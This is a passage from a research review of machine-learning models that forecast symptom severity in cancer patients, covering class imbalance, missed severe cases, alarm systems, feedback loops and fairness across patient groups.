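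On this measure, always predicting 0 does very badly (8.72), and the model (3.52) does better than repeating the last score (3.88). However, predicting the worst possible pain (10) for every patient would do better than all three. At every true score, the errors of "always 0" and "always 10" add up to 10, so their weighted errors do too, which gives "always 10" a weighted error of 1.28. For tiredness, "always 0" had a weighted error of 8.43, so "always 10" would get 1.57, while the best model got 2.27. Because a useless rule gets a lower weighted error than every model, this measure cannot show that a model is good enough to use.

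The model's lead over the last score also depends on the weights. In a plain average of the eleven rows, the last score has the lower error, 2.19 against the model's 2.34. It would also have the lower error in an average over all patients, because most patients are at the low scores, where it is more accurate. The model's error was at most 2.67 at every score except 10, so its weighted error could reach 3.52 only if score 10 had at least 48% of the total weight. Most of the model's advantage therefore comes from the few patients who reported 10.

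A clinic might still accept small errors for patients with little pain in return for better forecasts for patients in severe pain. Weights based on rarity don't reflect that trade-off, though, because a false alarm takes the same amount of a nurse's time whether severe pain is common or rare.

The study does not include a version of the model trained without SMOTE, so it cannot show whether the synthetic cases improved the forecasts for severe pain. It also does not report sensitivity or break down errors by sex, age or race.

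The abstract says that SMOTE resolved the class imbalance, which is true of the training data, where every score became equally common. But the results section describes the model as "still unfair towards individuals with stronger pain" and says it would probably need further work before clinics could use it. The errors in the table support this assessment.

### Testing the model as a way to schedule surveys

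Bhati, Jones and Durand later worked with a larger Canadian team on REACH, a web-based system that asks cancer patients about problems such as pain and fatigue and directs them to rehabilitation services. Lopez, Neil-Sztramko and colleagues (2025) describe in *Use of an Integrated Knowledge Translation Approach* how the team considered using a model to time each patient's next survey. If the model predicted low scores for a patient, the system could survey that patient less often.

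The team used LightGBM and SMOTE again, on the records of 36,574 patients from one of the hospitals that would use REACH. The errors were again larger at higher scores. In the first test, the model always had the patient's last score. In the second, which was closer to real use, it received a new score only if its own earlier prediction had led to a survey.

This matters because an underestimate can lead the system to skip the survey that would correct it. Suppose a patient's pain rises from 2 to 8, but the model predicts a 2 and the system skips the survey. The next prediction still starts from the old score of 2, so it will probably be low too, and the system may skip another survey. Lopez and colleagues found that errors could build up in this way and that performance fell quickly once the model was used to decide when to survey patients. They decided not to use it, and REACH now runs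 at four Canadian cancer centres without the model.

Lopez and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the scarcity of data at high scores. The second test shows a separate problem. Even a model trained on balanced data would lose accuracy if it depended on recent scores and clinics stopped collecting them because of its predictions.

### How many severe cases do other models catch?

Sensitivity is more useful to a clinic than average error because it shows what share of patients with severe symptoms the model would miss. In *Artificial neural networks for simultaneously predicting the risk of multiple co‐occurring symptoms*, Xuyi, Seow and Sutradhar used the records of 46,104 adults in Ontario who received a cancer diagnosis between 2008 and 2015. Their neural network used 39 facts about each patient from the first three months after diagnosis, including the cancer's stage, treatments,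 other diseases and all nine ESAS symptoms. It predicted the risk of three problems over the next six months. The team tested it on 10,498 patients whose records were not used in training.

| Problem | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Positive predictive value (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 5.4% | 61% | 69% | 0.71 | 10% |
| Moderate to severe depression | 8.2% | 69% | 65% | 0.73 | 15% |
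| Poor wellbeing | 7.2% | 63% | 64% | 0.70 | 12% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the model does not flag. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the average predicted risk is close to the true base rate.

Of every 1,000 patients, about 54 would have severe pain. The model would flag about 326 patients, including 33 of those 54, and miss the other 21. It was right for only 69% of patients, whereas never flagging anyone would be right for 95%. Catching more severe cases lowered its accuracy, so its threshold must have been low, probably below 10%.

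Xuyi and colleagues report that the network's predictions were too high for low-risk patients and accurate for those at highest risk, so it did not underestimate risk overall. It missed cases of severe pain because its predictors were weak. Many patients who later had severe pain looked much like patients who did not. The records also had no information on pain medication, and the team thought that information might have helped.

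*Machine Learning Risk Stratification Approach Using Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026) followed 25,592 cancer survivors for 36 months and predicted symptom burden month by month. When the model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, it caught 46.7% of the symptom events. The Ontario network caught a larger share but flagged about a third of the patients. The monthly model may have done better with fewer flags because it could use recent records, while the network predicted a six-month period from the preceding three months of records. The two studies also predicted different outcomes, so this comparison is rough.

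The 2026 study measured performance with the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so even a useful model can have a low AUPRC when the outcome is rare. For symptom burden, the AUPRC was 0.071 with clinical data alone and 0.132 with patients' own reports added. If the model using clinical data alone did at least as well as guessing, the base rate was no higher than 7.1%, so at most a third of the flags in the top 10% were correct.

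These patient reports nearly doubled the AUPRC, and longer histories helped further. Bhati and colleagues likewise found that the previous score was a leading predictor. A model will therefore probably be least useful for patients who rarely fill in surveys.

Yan and colleagues predicted a symptom's severity level instead of its risk. Their data had five levels for pain in head and neck cancer and bowel pain in prostate cancer, and three for sleep discomfort in breast cancer. The breast cancer test set had 361 patients at the mildest level, 131 at the middle level and 22 at the most severe. Their best model overall was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted the right level for 74.0% of the breast cancer test patients, while always predicting the mildest level would have been right for 70.2%.

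In the version of the paper published in 2025, the random forest found 6 of the 22 severe cases (27.3%), and XGBoost, another tree-based model, found 9. Both had trained on data in which oversampling had made the three levels equally common. With only 22 severe cases, these shares are uncertain. Finding 6 of 22 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 13% to 48%.

Yan and colleagues also published confusion matrices, which count how often a model assigns patients at each true level to each predicted level. Most mistakes were between neighbouring levels, such as 3 and 4 on the five-level pain scale. The random forest was best at predicting the middle levels, while logistic regression was best at predicting the rarest and most severe one. The random forest usually had the best overall figures, so a hospital choosing by overall performance would have passed over the model that was best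 at finding severe pain.

The 2025 version also tried active learning, in which several models classify unlabelled cases and researchers label the cases on which the models' predictions differ most. They started with a tenth of the training data and added 500 cases in ten rounds. The random forest then found 20 of the 22 severe cases and XGBoost found 18, although both became worse at the middle level. The gain is large, but the paper tested several strategies with as many as six types of model on the same 22 patients, so the best result is probably partly due to chance.

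In the group's 2026 paper, *Fine-tuning Zero-shot Large Language Models for Patient-reported Outcomes*, Yan, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to identify severe depression from the wording of prostate cancer patients' answers. Of 10,931 records, 665 (6%) showed severe depression. The model found 80% of these, and 57% of the records it flagged were severe cases.

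Those figures cannot come from a test set in which only 6% of the records were severe. The model would have had to flag just 4% of the other patients, which would give an AUROC of at least 0.77, but the reported AUROC is 0.75. The test set must therefore have had a larger share of severe cases than the full data. If risk scores followed bell curves with the same spread among severe and other patients, a model with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to flag about 45% of the other patients to catch 80% of severe cases. In a clinic where 6% of patients had severe depression, only about one flag in ten would then be correct, much as in the Ontario study.

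The nausea alarms that Yuan and colleagues tested detected a smaller share of cases, but a larger share of the alarms were correct.

### How studies report rare outcomes

*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict Symptoms in People With Cancer* (Zeinali, Youn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies published by August 2023. Most were small. Eight had fewer than 100 patients, 27 had between 100 and 1,000, and seven had more. The average was 1,686 patients, but it falls to about 600 without the Ontario study of 46,104. If a symptom is severe in 5% of 600 patients, a model has 30 severe cases to learn from, and fewer once the researchers set some aside for testing.

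The most common performance measure in these studies was the area under the curve, which does not depend on a threshold and so does not show how many severe cases a clinic would catch. The reviewers found only one study that tested its model on patients outside its own data, and that test included 25 people. Zeinali and colleagues discuss sample size and data cleaning at length but not class imbalance.

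In *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures*, Wójcik, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies from many fields of medicine, most often orthopaedics and cancer care. All used patients' reports as predictors, and about two thirds also predicted a patient-reported outcome. Of the 89 studies that predicted categories, 14 did not report how many patients were in each category. The other 75 all predicted two categories, so a model with eleven levels, like that of Bhati and colleagues, is unusual.

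In 64 of those 75 studies, the larger category held more than 60% of the patients. Of those 64 studies, 29 never mentioned the imbalance and 13 mentioned it but left the data as they were. The other 22 tried to balance the categories, using various methods and often without explaining the choice.

Wójcik and colleagues treat unbalanced training data as a fault because they think it keeps models from learning properly. Simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues suggest that researchers can reasonably leave the data unbalanced if they also set a sensible threshold. Readers need the model's sensitivity to judge the result, but only 44 of the 94 studies reported it.

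Few of the models were close to clinical use. Ten studies had tested a model on an outside dataset, three had built one into a prototype, and none reported using one in routine care. Most studies gave patients' age and sex, but only 24 of the 94 gave ethnicity. Those 24 reported only the ethnic makeup of their data, which does not show whether the models missed severe symptoms more often in some groups than in others.

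## How does an underestimate change the care a patient gets?

An underestimate affects a patient only if someone acts on it, or does nothing because of it. None of the 94 studies that Wójcik and colleagues reviewed reported using a model in routine care. The evidence on how underestimates affect care therefore comes from a simulated alarm system, trials in which patients reported their own symptoms, and trials of models that predict other events, such as emergency visits.

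### From a predicted score to a decision

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of clinical models in general, describes five ways to deliver a prediction to staff. A pop-up interrupts the clinician. A dashboard shows the score to anyone who looks. A worklist ranks the patients above a threshold, an order set offers recommended drugs or tests when the risk is high, and a message alerts a particular nurse or team. A clinic can also use a model to set how often it surveys a patient, as the REACH team considered doing.

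The consequences of an underestimate depend on how the clinic uses the prediction:

| Use of the prediction | If the prediction is too low | Who could still notice the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm before a treatment | The patient gets no preventive drug or extra call | The clinician, if the symptom has already begun |
| Ranked call list | The nurse calls later or not at all | The patient, by phoning the clinic |
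| Prompt for a referral | The clinician sees no prompt | A clinician who thinks of the referral anyway |
| Score on a dashboard | The low number looks reassuring | A clinician who asks anyway |
| Survey schedule | The system skips the next survey | The patient, by phoning the clinic |

An alarm adds to usual care, so a patient the model misses should still get the care every patient got before. But if the model sets the survey schedule, an underestimate can remove a check the patient would otherwise have had.

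Reassurance can also do harm if the predicted risk is too low. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2020), a physician described families anxious about leaving a relative overnight on a hospital ward. The hospital's model predicted a low risk, and staff shared this to reassure them. If the prediction had been too low, the families might have gone home when they could have stayed and noticed a change in the patient.

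### Simulated alarms in Ontario

Yuan and colleagues worked out what a symptom alarm system would do, using the records of 3,229 patients with cancers of the airways or digestive tract. Together these patients had 20,267 intravenous drug treatments at one Toronto centre between 2014 and 2019. The models used the drugs, blood tests, earlier emergency visits and previous symptom scores to predict a rise of three or more ESAS points within 30 days. The team developed them on the 2,269 patients who started treatment before October 2017 and tested them on the 960 who started later.

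This target does not match the severe band. A rise from 0 to 3 counts as a deterioration, but a rise from 5 to 7, which makes the symptom severe, does not. The team also excluded treatments if the symptom was already severe beforehand, so a patient who has had a pain score of 8 for months would never set off a pain alarm.

The team first set each symptom's model to raise an alarm before 10% of treatments, a rate its oncologists thought would be manageable. A marked rise in nausea followed 9.2% of treatments, or about 92 in every 1,000. The alarms would catch about 32 of these rises (34.5%) and miss 60. Staff would also get about 80 false alarms, since only 28.5% of the alarms were correct.

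An alarm for at least one of the nine symptoms preceded 35.7% of treatments. The figure would have been 61% if alarms for different symptoms had been unrelated, so they tended to cluster on the same treatments. To reduce the number of alarms for staff, the team also tried two ways of limiting the total alarm rate to 10%.

One way was to set the same quota for every symptom, with alarms before 1.11% of treatments. More of the alarms were correct, but the quota severely limits sensitivity. Even if every nausea alarm were correct, 11 alarms per 1,000 treatments would catch only 11 of the 92 deteriorations, or 12%.

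The other way was to use a single threshold of 41% for all symptoms. Anxiety and nausea, which had the lowest rates of deterioration, then got no alarms. A patient with a 35% risk of worse nausea, nearly four times the base rate, would not trigger one. The alarms disappeared because the team applied one threshold to symptoms with different base rates. The predicted risks were not generally too low, since the models were reasonably well calibrated.

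A 41% threshold makes sense only if missing a deterioration is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The 22.9% threshold the team had used for nausea implies a ratio of 3.4. The single threshold also removed the alarms for anxiety and nausea, which clinicians can act to prevent. Yuan and colleagues mention a psychological therapy that can prevent anxiety. Losing the nausea alarms may matter less because doctors already prescribe preventive drugs for nausea. In the 10% scheme, anxiety alarms also had the strongest link to emergency visits of any symptom, with the odds of a visit 2.7 times as high in the 30 days after an alarm as after a treatment without one.

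The simulation is limited by missing data, because the records for about 41% of treatments lacked a symptom score from before or after the treatment. Patients who reported symptoms and those who did not had generally similar characteristics, but the team could not check how well the alarms would work for those who did not report.

The team then tested the models on 12,079 patients at 82 other Ontario cancer centres. The average AUROC held up, at 0.67 for anxiety and 0.73 for drowsiness, but it varied widely between centres, ranging from 0.32 to 0.77 for appetite. An AUROC of 0.32 means patients who got worse usually had a lower predicted risk than patients who did not, so an alarm system at that centre would direct staff to the wrong people.

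Some of this spread is due to chance, because small centres had few deteriorations to predict. But for six of the nine symptoms, the spread was larger than chance would explain. None of the centre characteristics the team tested accounted for it, so a clinic could not tell in advance whether the models would work there. Yuan and colleagues recommend monitoring and adjusting the models at each centre. The main text of their article does not break the results down by patients' sex, age or income.

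### Does acting on symptoms help?

A missed alert matters only if the alert would have helped the patient. In the PRO-TECT trial, where staff received alerts about severe or worsening symptom scores, Basch and colleagues found an average of 1.02 emergency visits per patient over 12 months, compared with 1.30 under usual care. The median time until physical function deteriorated was also longer, at 12.6 months compared with 8.5.

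The evidence on survival is mixed. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* describes an earlier trial by Basch's team in which monitored patients survived for 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for the others. PRO-TECT found no difference, and neither did a 2026 trial of symptom monitoring with nurse support, according to Oncology News Australia's *Digital symptom monitoring with nurse support helps maintain quality of life* (2026). Even if monitoring doesn't extend survival, patients who go without it lose the substantial benefits of avoiding emergency visits and staying active for longer.

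These trials used scores that patients reported, not predictions. Patients in PRO-TECT completed 91.5% of the weekly surveys, so their clinics rarely had to guess how they felt. A prediction would have given those clinics extra time to act before a symptom got worse, but no monitoring trial measured how much that time helps patients.

### Extra visits for patients at high risk

Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020), in *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, tested what happens when clinicians act on a prediction. Their model estimated the risk that a patient would need an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay during radiotherapy at Duke University's cancer centre. It assessed 963 courses of treatment in the first half of 2019 and rated 361 at a risk of 10% or more. The team randomly assigned 311 of these to the usual weekly check or two checks a week.

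Patients received acute care in 22.3% of the courses with weekly checks and 12.3% of those with twice-weekly checks. The extra visits took a median of five minutes. Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues later estimated in *Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy* that the extra visits cost $155 per course, while average total medical costs fell from $3,110 to $1,494.

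The model rated the other 602 courses as low risk, and about 16 of them (2.7%) led to acute care. If extra visits had reduced acute care by the same proportion as in the flagged group, about 7 of those 16 courses would have avoided it. Without a better model, the clinic would have had to provide extra visits in all 602 courses to prevent those 7 cases. That is about 85 courses for each case prevented, compared with 10 among the courses that the model flagged. This estimate is rough because the trial did not give low-risk patients extra visits.

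The SHIELD-RT model missed a larger share of cases outside the trial. Elia, Benson and colleagues report in *Multi-Institutional Validation of the SHIELD-RT Machine Learning Model* that its sensitivity was 69.8% in the trial but 54.6% and 58.0% at two other institutions. The same team found in *Community-Based Health System Validation of the SHIELD-RT Machine Learning Model* that its sensitivity was also 58.0% in a community health system, where 5.0% of the courses rated as low risk led to acute care.

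SHIELD-RT shows that extra visits help patients that a model flags as high-risk. It does not show that using a model to choose patients is better than letting clinicians choose, because every patient in the randomised comparison had a high predicted risk.

### No trial of symptom-prediction alarms

No published trial appears to have tested alarms that respond to predicted symptom scores. Researchers have used the PRO-TECT data to build models that predict worsening symptoms, but only after the trial had ended, as *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* reports. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting with a silent deployment, in which a model runs on current patients but staff don't see its predictions. Members of their group have done this with a model of emergency visits, as *Prospective silent deployment and evaluation of an intelligent machine learning model* (Kabir, He and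 colleagues) describes. A silent deployment can measure how many cases a model misses in real use, but not how clinicians respond.

Two cancer programmes have put risk models into practice. One, described in *Systematic Review of Interventions to Optimize Emergency Department Care* (den Duijn, Muharam and colleagues, 2026), gave more support to patients whom a model rated as high risk, and emergency visit rates fell from 0.47 to 0.27. In the other, monthly emergency visits fell from 13.7 to 11.5 per 100 patients, but its researchers reported no statistical test. Both models predicted acute care use, not symptom scores.

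The strongest evidence that a prediction alarm can improve outcomes comes from hospital wards. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, in which an algorithm used nurses' notes to predict whether a patient would deteriorate. In the units with the algorithm, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others. This result may not apply to cancer patients whose pain is getting worse, because they are usually at home, while ward nurses can go to the bedside as soon as an alarm sounds.

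### Limited staff time and alarm fatigue

In a clinic that gives 200 treatments a week, a 10% alarm rate for each symptom would lead to at least one alarm for about 71 treatments. If each took five minutes, like the extra visits in SHIELD-RT, staff would need about six hours a week. Limiting alarms to 10% of treatments overall would reduce this to 20 treatments and less than two hours, but the clinic would catch fewer deteriorations.

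Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alarms, or respond more slowly, after receiving too many unimportant ones. It lowers the system's sensitivity in practice, even when the model stays the same. If staff acted on only 80% of the nausea alarms, the share of deteriorations that got a response would fall from 34.5% to about 28%.

Alerts can create a lot of work for staff. In the German breast cancer trial, Karsten and colleagues recorded 3,019 alerts from 24,180 questionnaires. Staff contacted the patient after 2,559 of them, usually within 48 hours, and 48.5% of these contacts led to no intervention. These alerts followed declines that patients had already reported. Staff would probably waste more calls on alarms about future symptoms, since 71.5% of the nausea alarms in the Toronto simulation were wrong.

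*Providers' perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* reports that the German staff did not seem overwhelmed, but that all centres received an allowance for each patient they enrolled. A busy clinic without extra money might respond to fewer alerts. The trial's published results do not show whether responses became slower over time, so they are not a test of alarm fatigue.

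Nurses generally favour such predictions. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, Nicholson (2026) interviewed 15 US oncology nurses about a hypothetical symptom model. All 15 thought that knowing a patient's risk early would be helpful, and 11 expected it to save time or make them more efficient. One wondered what to do about a predicted fever in a patient with no signs of infection. The nurses had no alarms to answer, so their opinions do not show how they would react to several false alarms a day.

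### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A clinician who sees a low predicted pain score might ask fewer questions about pain, or take a patient's complaint less seriously.

SHIELD-RT provides only indirect evidence on this. At the first extra visit, clinicians estimated each patient's risk of acute care, knowing only that the model had put it at 10% or more. Their median estimate was 10%, and half of their estimates were between 5% and 15%. The model's median estimate for these patients was 19.6%. The clinicians may have anchored on the 10% threshold, but 12.3% of the patients did need acute care, so 10% was also a reasonable estimate. No comparison group made estimates without knowing that the model had flagged the patients.

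The trial could not test false reassurance either. Clinicians did not know which patients with ordinary weekly checks the model had flagged, so a patient without extra visits could have had a high or low predicted risk. In routine use, they would know that an unflagged patient had a low predicted risk. To measure the effect, researchers could ask clinicians to estimate a patient's risk, show them a prediction that is sometimes deliberately too low, and record how much they revise their estimates.

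### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a model's predictions change the data that later predictions depend on. Lopez and colleagues found one in their REACH tests, where low predictions led the system to skip the surveys that would have corrected those predictions.

Successful care can also cause underestimates if a model is retrained on the outcomes of patients who received that care. In SHIELD-RT, the model's predicted risks were higher than the observed rates among patients with extra visits, although mostly within the margin of error. The visits appear to have prevented some of the events that the model predicted. The team did not retrain the model during the trial, but a hospital that used it for years probably would.

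Suppose a group of patients has a 15% risk of acute care with weekly checks. The model flags them, and a second weekly visit cuts the risk by 45%, to about 8%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the extra visits, the model will estimate such patients' risk at about 8%. This is below the 10% threshold, so they will lose the second visit, and their risk will return to 15%.

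Symptom models could have the same problem. If nurses prevented severe nausea in the patients a model flagged, the new records would contain fewer severe scores, and a model retrained on them would underestimate the risk of patients who still needed help. The hospital could avoid this by recording which patients received extra care because they were flagged, or by continuing to train on records from patients who did not.

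### Can a clinician correct a low prediction?

Clinicians can catch an underestimate by talking to the patient. If a model predicts a pain score of 2 but the patient arrives in severe pain, the clinician can ignore the prediction. This works well when the symptom has already begun and someone asks about it. A completed ESAS form would also show the true score.

The conversation is less useful when the prediction is about the next 30 days. A patient who will have severe nausea next week may feel well today, so neither the patient nor the clinician has a reason to doubt a low prediction. The clinician might still know that a drug often causes nausea, but that knowledge helps less with symptoms such as pain and tiredness, which have many causes.

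Patients do not always mention symptoms, even severe ones. In Healio's *Electronic symptom reporting reduces ED visits, improves quality of life* (2025), Basch says that patients at home may not know when to call the doctor. During a visit, they may be reluctant to bring up a symptom or may think it is normal, and clinicians may be too busy with other matters to ask. If a nurse does not phone because the predicted severity is low, the patient also loses that chance to mention the symptom.

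A clinician who misses a symptom when using a model might have missed it without one, and if so, the underestimate did not change the patient's care. Hallet and colleagues note that few clinicians in Ontario reported looking at the symptom scores they already had, so even a perfect forecast might have made little difference there.

Limited staff time makes the comparison harder. Suppose a nurse can phone 20 of the clinic's 200 patients each week, and about 18 of the 200 will have a marked rise in nausea. If the nurse picks patients at random, the calls will reach about 2 of the 18. If the nurse follows the model's alarms, which have a positive predictive value of 28.5%, the calls will reach about 6. Following the alarms triples the number of patients who get help in time, but about one patient whose nausea will get worse, and who would have been phoned under random selection, no longer gets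 a call.

An experienced nurse would choose better than chance, so the model's advantage would be smaller and more patients could lose a call they would otherwise have received. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were planning a randomised trial comparing extra visits directed by the model with extra visits directed by clinicians' estimates of risk. A similar trial for symptoms would show whether patients whose symptoms the model underestimates fare worse than they would under a clinician's judgement.

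## When does missing severe symptoms become a disparity between groups?

A model that misses severe symptoms adds to a disparity only if it leaves one group further behind another than it would have been without the model. To link missed symptoms to disparities, Bhati and colleagues cite only *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* by Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), which deals with a different problem.

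### Rare outcomes and small groups

Rajkomar and colleagues list 13 biases that can arise when researchers design a model, collect its training data or put it to use. One is "minority bias", which occurs when the data include too few patients from a protected group (one that has faced discrimination in the past) for the model to learn the correct patterns. In their hypothetical example, a hospital trains an alarm on too few African American patients, and the alarm then misses more of the African American patients who are about to deteriorate. The problem in this example is group under-representation, and the list does not include class imbalance.

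Class imbalance and disparities between groups are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call a rare class a "minority class", and Bhati and colleagues use that term for the less common pain scores. Bhati and colleagues also aim for "equal performance" across the eleven scores, while Rajkomar and colleagues use the same phrase for performance across social groups.

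Other biases on the list are more relevant to symptom prediction. Missing-data bias occurs when one group's records have more gaps than another's. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome means different things for different patients. "Informed mistrust" occurs when patients leave out information, or avoid a clinic, because people like them have been mistreated before.

*Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018), an editorial published alongside Rajkomar and colleagues' article, describes two ways a model can harm a protected group. It can be less accurate for that group, or it can accurately predict an outcome that already reflects unequal treatment. Rajkomar and colleagues give an example of the second, adapted from a case at the University of Chicago's hospital. A model predicts which patients could go home earliest, so that case managers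 can prevent delays for them. If patients from poorer, mostly African American neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, case managers who follow an accurate model will help patients from richer, mostly white neighbourhoods instead. Such a model could widen a disparity even if every outcome were equally common.

### Three kinds of fairness

Rajkomar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fairness:

- **Equal outcomes** means that the groups benefit equally from the model. In the weaker version, both groups gain by a similar amount. In the stronger version, the existing gap between them also shrinks.
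- **Equal performance** means that the model is equally accurate for each group. This could mean equal sensitivity, equal sensitivity and specificity, or equal positive predictive value.
- **Equal allocation** means that the model directs a proportionate share of help to each group, whether or not its predictions are correct. Researchers may first adjust for differences in how ill the groups are.

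They consider equal outcomes the most important, but it is hard to know in advance whether a model will achieve them. Equal performance and equal allocation are easier to check before a clinic uses the model. The best measure of performance depends on which error does more harm. If the main danger is that nobody notices a patient's pain, sensitivity should be equal across groups. If alarms are wrong more often for one group, clinicians may learn to ignore that group's alarms, so positive predictive value should be equal.

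Equal model performance does not guarantee equal outcomes, because a treatment may work less well for one group. If clinicians know the model predicts a group's symptoms poorly, they may compensate by watching that group more closely.

### Equal detection and unequal misses

Suppose severe symptoms affect 10% of patients in group A and 5% in group B, and a model has a sensitivity of 30% in both. Among 1,000 patients from each group, 100 in A and 50 in B have severe symptoms, and the model misses 70 of them in A and 35 in B. It misses twice as many patients in A, although it is equally good at finding severe cases in both groups.

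Suppose the model also flags 4% of the patients without severe symptoms in each group. It flags 66 patients in A, of whom 30 have severe symptoms, and 53 in B, of whom 15 do. Positive predictive value is therefore 45% in A and 28% in B, even though sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can make all three measures equal, and Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that clinicians and ethicists have to help choose among them.

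A model that cannot distinguish the groups would give all 119 flagged patients the same 38% risk, which is too low for the patients in group A and too high for those in group B.

A model that can tell the groups apart often has higher sensitivity in the group with the higher base rate. For example, a warning sign that is eight times as common in patients with severe pain as in others can mean a 47% risk of severe pain in group A but 30% in group B, where severe pain is less common. If the clinic's threshold is 40%, the sign triggers an alarm in A but not in B.

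The table shows a larger hypothetical example, in which the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Predicted risk | Patients in A | Severe in A | Patients in B | Severe in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 160 | 64 | 60 | 24 |
| 10% | 240 | 24 | 90 | 9 |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 850 | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

With a 25% threshold for everyone, the clinic flags the patients in the top row. Sensitivity is higher in A (64%) than in B (48%), but the model still misses more severe cases in A, 36 compared with 26, because A has more of them overall.

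Making the groups equal on one measure can make them less equal on another. The clinic has 220 alarms to respond to, 160 in group A and 60 in group B. If it instead gave each group 110 alarms, starting with the patients at highest risk, it would find 44 severe cases in A and 29 in B. The total found would drop from 88 to 73, and missed cases in A would rise from 36 to 56. Equal allocation would therefore harm the group with more severe symptoms, unless the clinic first adjusted for the difference in need.

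To equalize sensitivity instead, the clinic could lower the threshold for group B until it also found 64% of severe cases there. It would have to flag about 80 more patients to find 8 more severe cases, and only 23% of the alarms in B would then be correct, compared with 40% in A.

If the disadvantaged group had the lower base rate of severe symptoms, the same shared threshold would result in lower sensitivity for that group. It therefore matters which group has severe symptoms more often, and this varies by symptom.

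### Who has more severe symptoms?

Patients from poorer areas report more severe symptoms, even in Ontario, where public insurance covers everyone. Philp and colleagues compared women with gynaecological cancers in the most deprived fifth of areas with those in the least deprived fifth, and immigrants with non-immigrants. *Prevalence, severity, and predictors of symptom burden among adolescents and young adults* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,296 Ontario cancer patients aged 15 to 29. It compared patients in the poorest urban neighbourhoods with those in the richest, and women with men.

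The table gives odds ratios for a severe ESAS score, adjusted for factors such as age and type of cancer. A ratio above 1 means the first group in the column heading had higher odds of a severe score. The ratios for deprivation are the inverse of the published ones, which use the most deprived fifth as the reference. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Symptom | Most v. least deprived areas | Immigrants v. others | Poorest v. richest areas, ages 15–29 | Women v. men, ages 15–29 |
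|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1.69 | 1.31 | 1.94 | 1.38 |
| Depression | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| Shortness of breath | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.96 | 1.11* |
| Tiredness | 1.43 | 1.03* | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| Nausea | 1.49 | 1.09* | 1.25* | 1.71 |
| Anxiety | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.81 |

The 10% and 5% in the worked example correspond to an odds ratio of 2.1, slightly more than the largest difference in the table. If 6% of women in the least deprived areas had severe pain, an odds ratio of 1.69 would mean that about 10% of otherwise similar women in the most deprived areas did too. If a model had the same sensitivity for both groups, the share of women whose severe pain it missed would be about 1.6 times as high in the most deprived areas.

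Immigrants had higher odds of severe pain than other patients but lower odds of severe anxiety. A calibrated model with one threshold for everyone would therefore tend to have higher sensitivity for severe pain in immigrants than in other patients, and lower sensitivity for severe anxiety.

Differences by race are less consistent. *Patient‐reported symptom burden in routine oncology care* (Bulls, Chang and colleagues, 2021) analysed the scores of 5,798 patients at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, who completed a 12-symptom version of ESAS. The team recorded the highest number of severe symptoms each patient ever reported on one form. Among patients expected to have at least one, Black patients had 24% more than White patients, and women had 20% more than men. The chance of having none did not detectably differ by race. Asian patients had 21% fewer severe symptoms than White patients, but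 the analysis included only 84 Asian patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients reported similar numbers of severe symptoms. Bulls and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the clinics had no Spanish version of the form, so patients who read only Spanish may be missing from the comparison. The records also did not include income or cancer treatment, which might explain some of the difference between Black and White patients.

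### Who is missing from the records?

*Examining disparities in large‐scale patient‐reported data capture using digital tools* (Rollison, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports who completed the electronic questionnaire for new patients at the same Florida cancer centre. The questionnaire has at least 87 questions, including some on current symptoms. Between 2014 and 2020, 79% of White patients completed it, compared with 68% of Black patients, as did 81% of non-Hispanic patients, compared with 68% of Hispanic patients.

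Language seems to account for much of the gap in questionnaire completion between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. Patients with cancer who preferred Spanish had 60% lower odds of completing the questionnaire than those who preferred English, and after adjustment for language, the difference between the two ethnic groups was not statistically significant. The electronic form was in English, and Spanish speakers could get only a shorter paper version. Black patients still had 41% lower odds of completing the questionnaire than White patients after adjustment.

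A cancer programme in Michigan also offered its symptom questionnaires only in English. *Exploratory analysis of electronic patient-reported outcomes collection* (Adjei Boakye, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 19,000 patients received an invitation and 45% responded, either online up to a week before a visit or on a tablet in the waiting room. Among respondents, 57% of Black patients used the tablet, compared with 38% of White patients. Very bad scores triggered an automatic referral, so patients who used the tablet could not get one as early as patients who answered online could. The study included only respondents, so it does not show which groups were less likely to respond.

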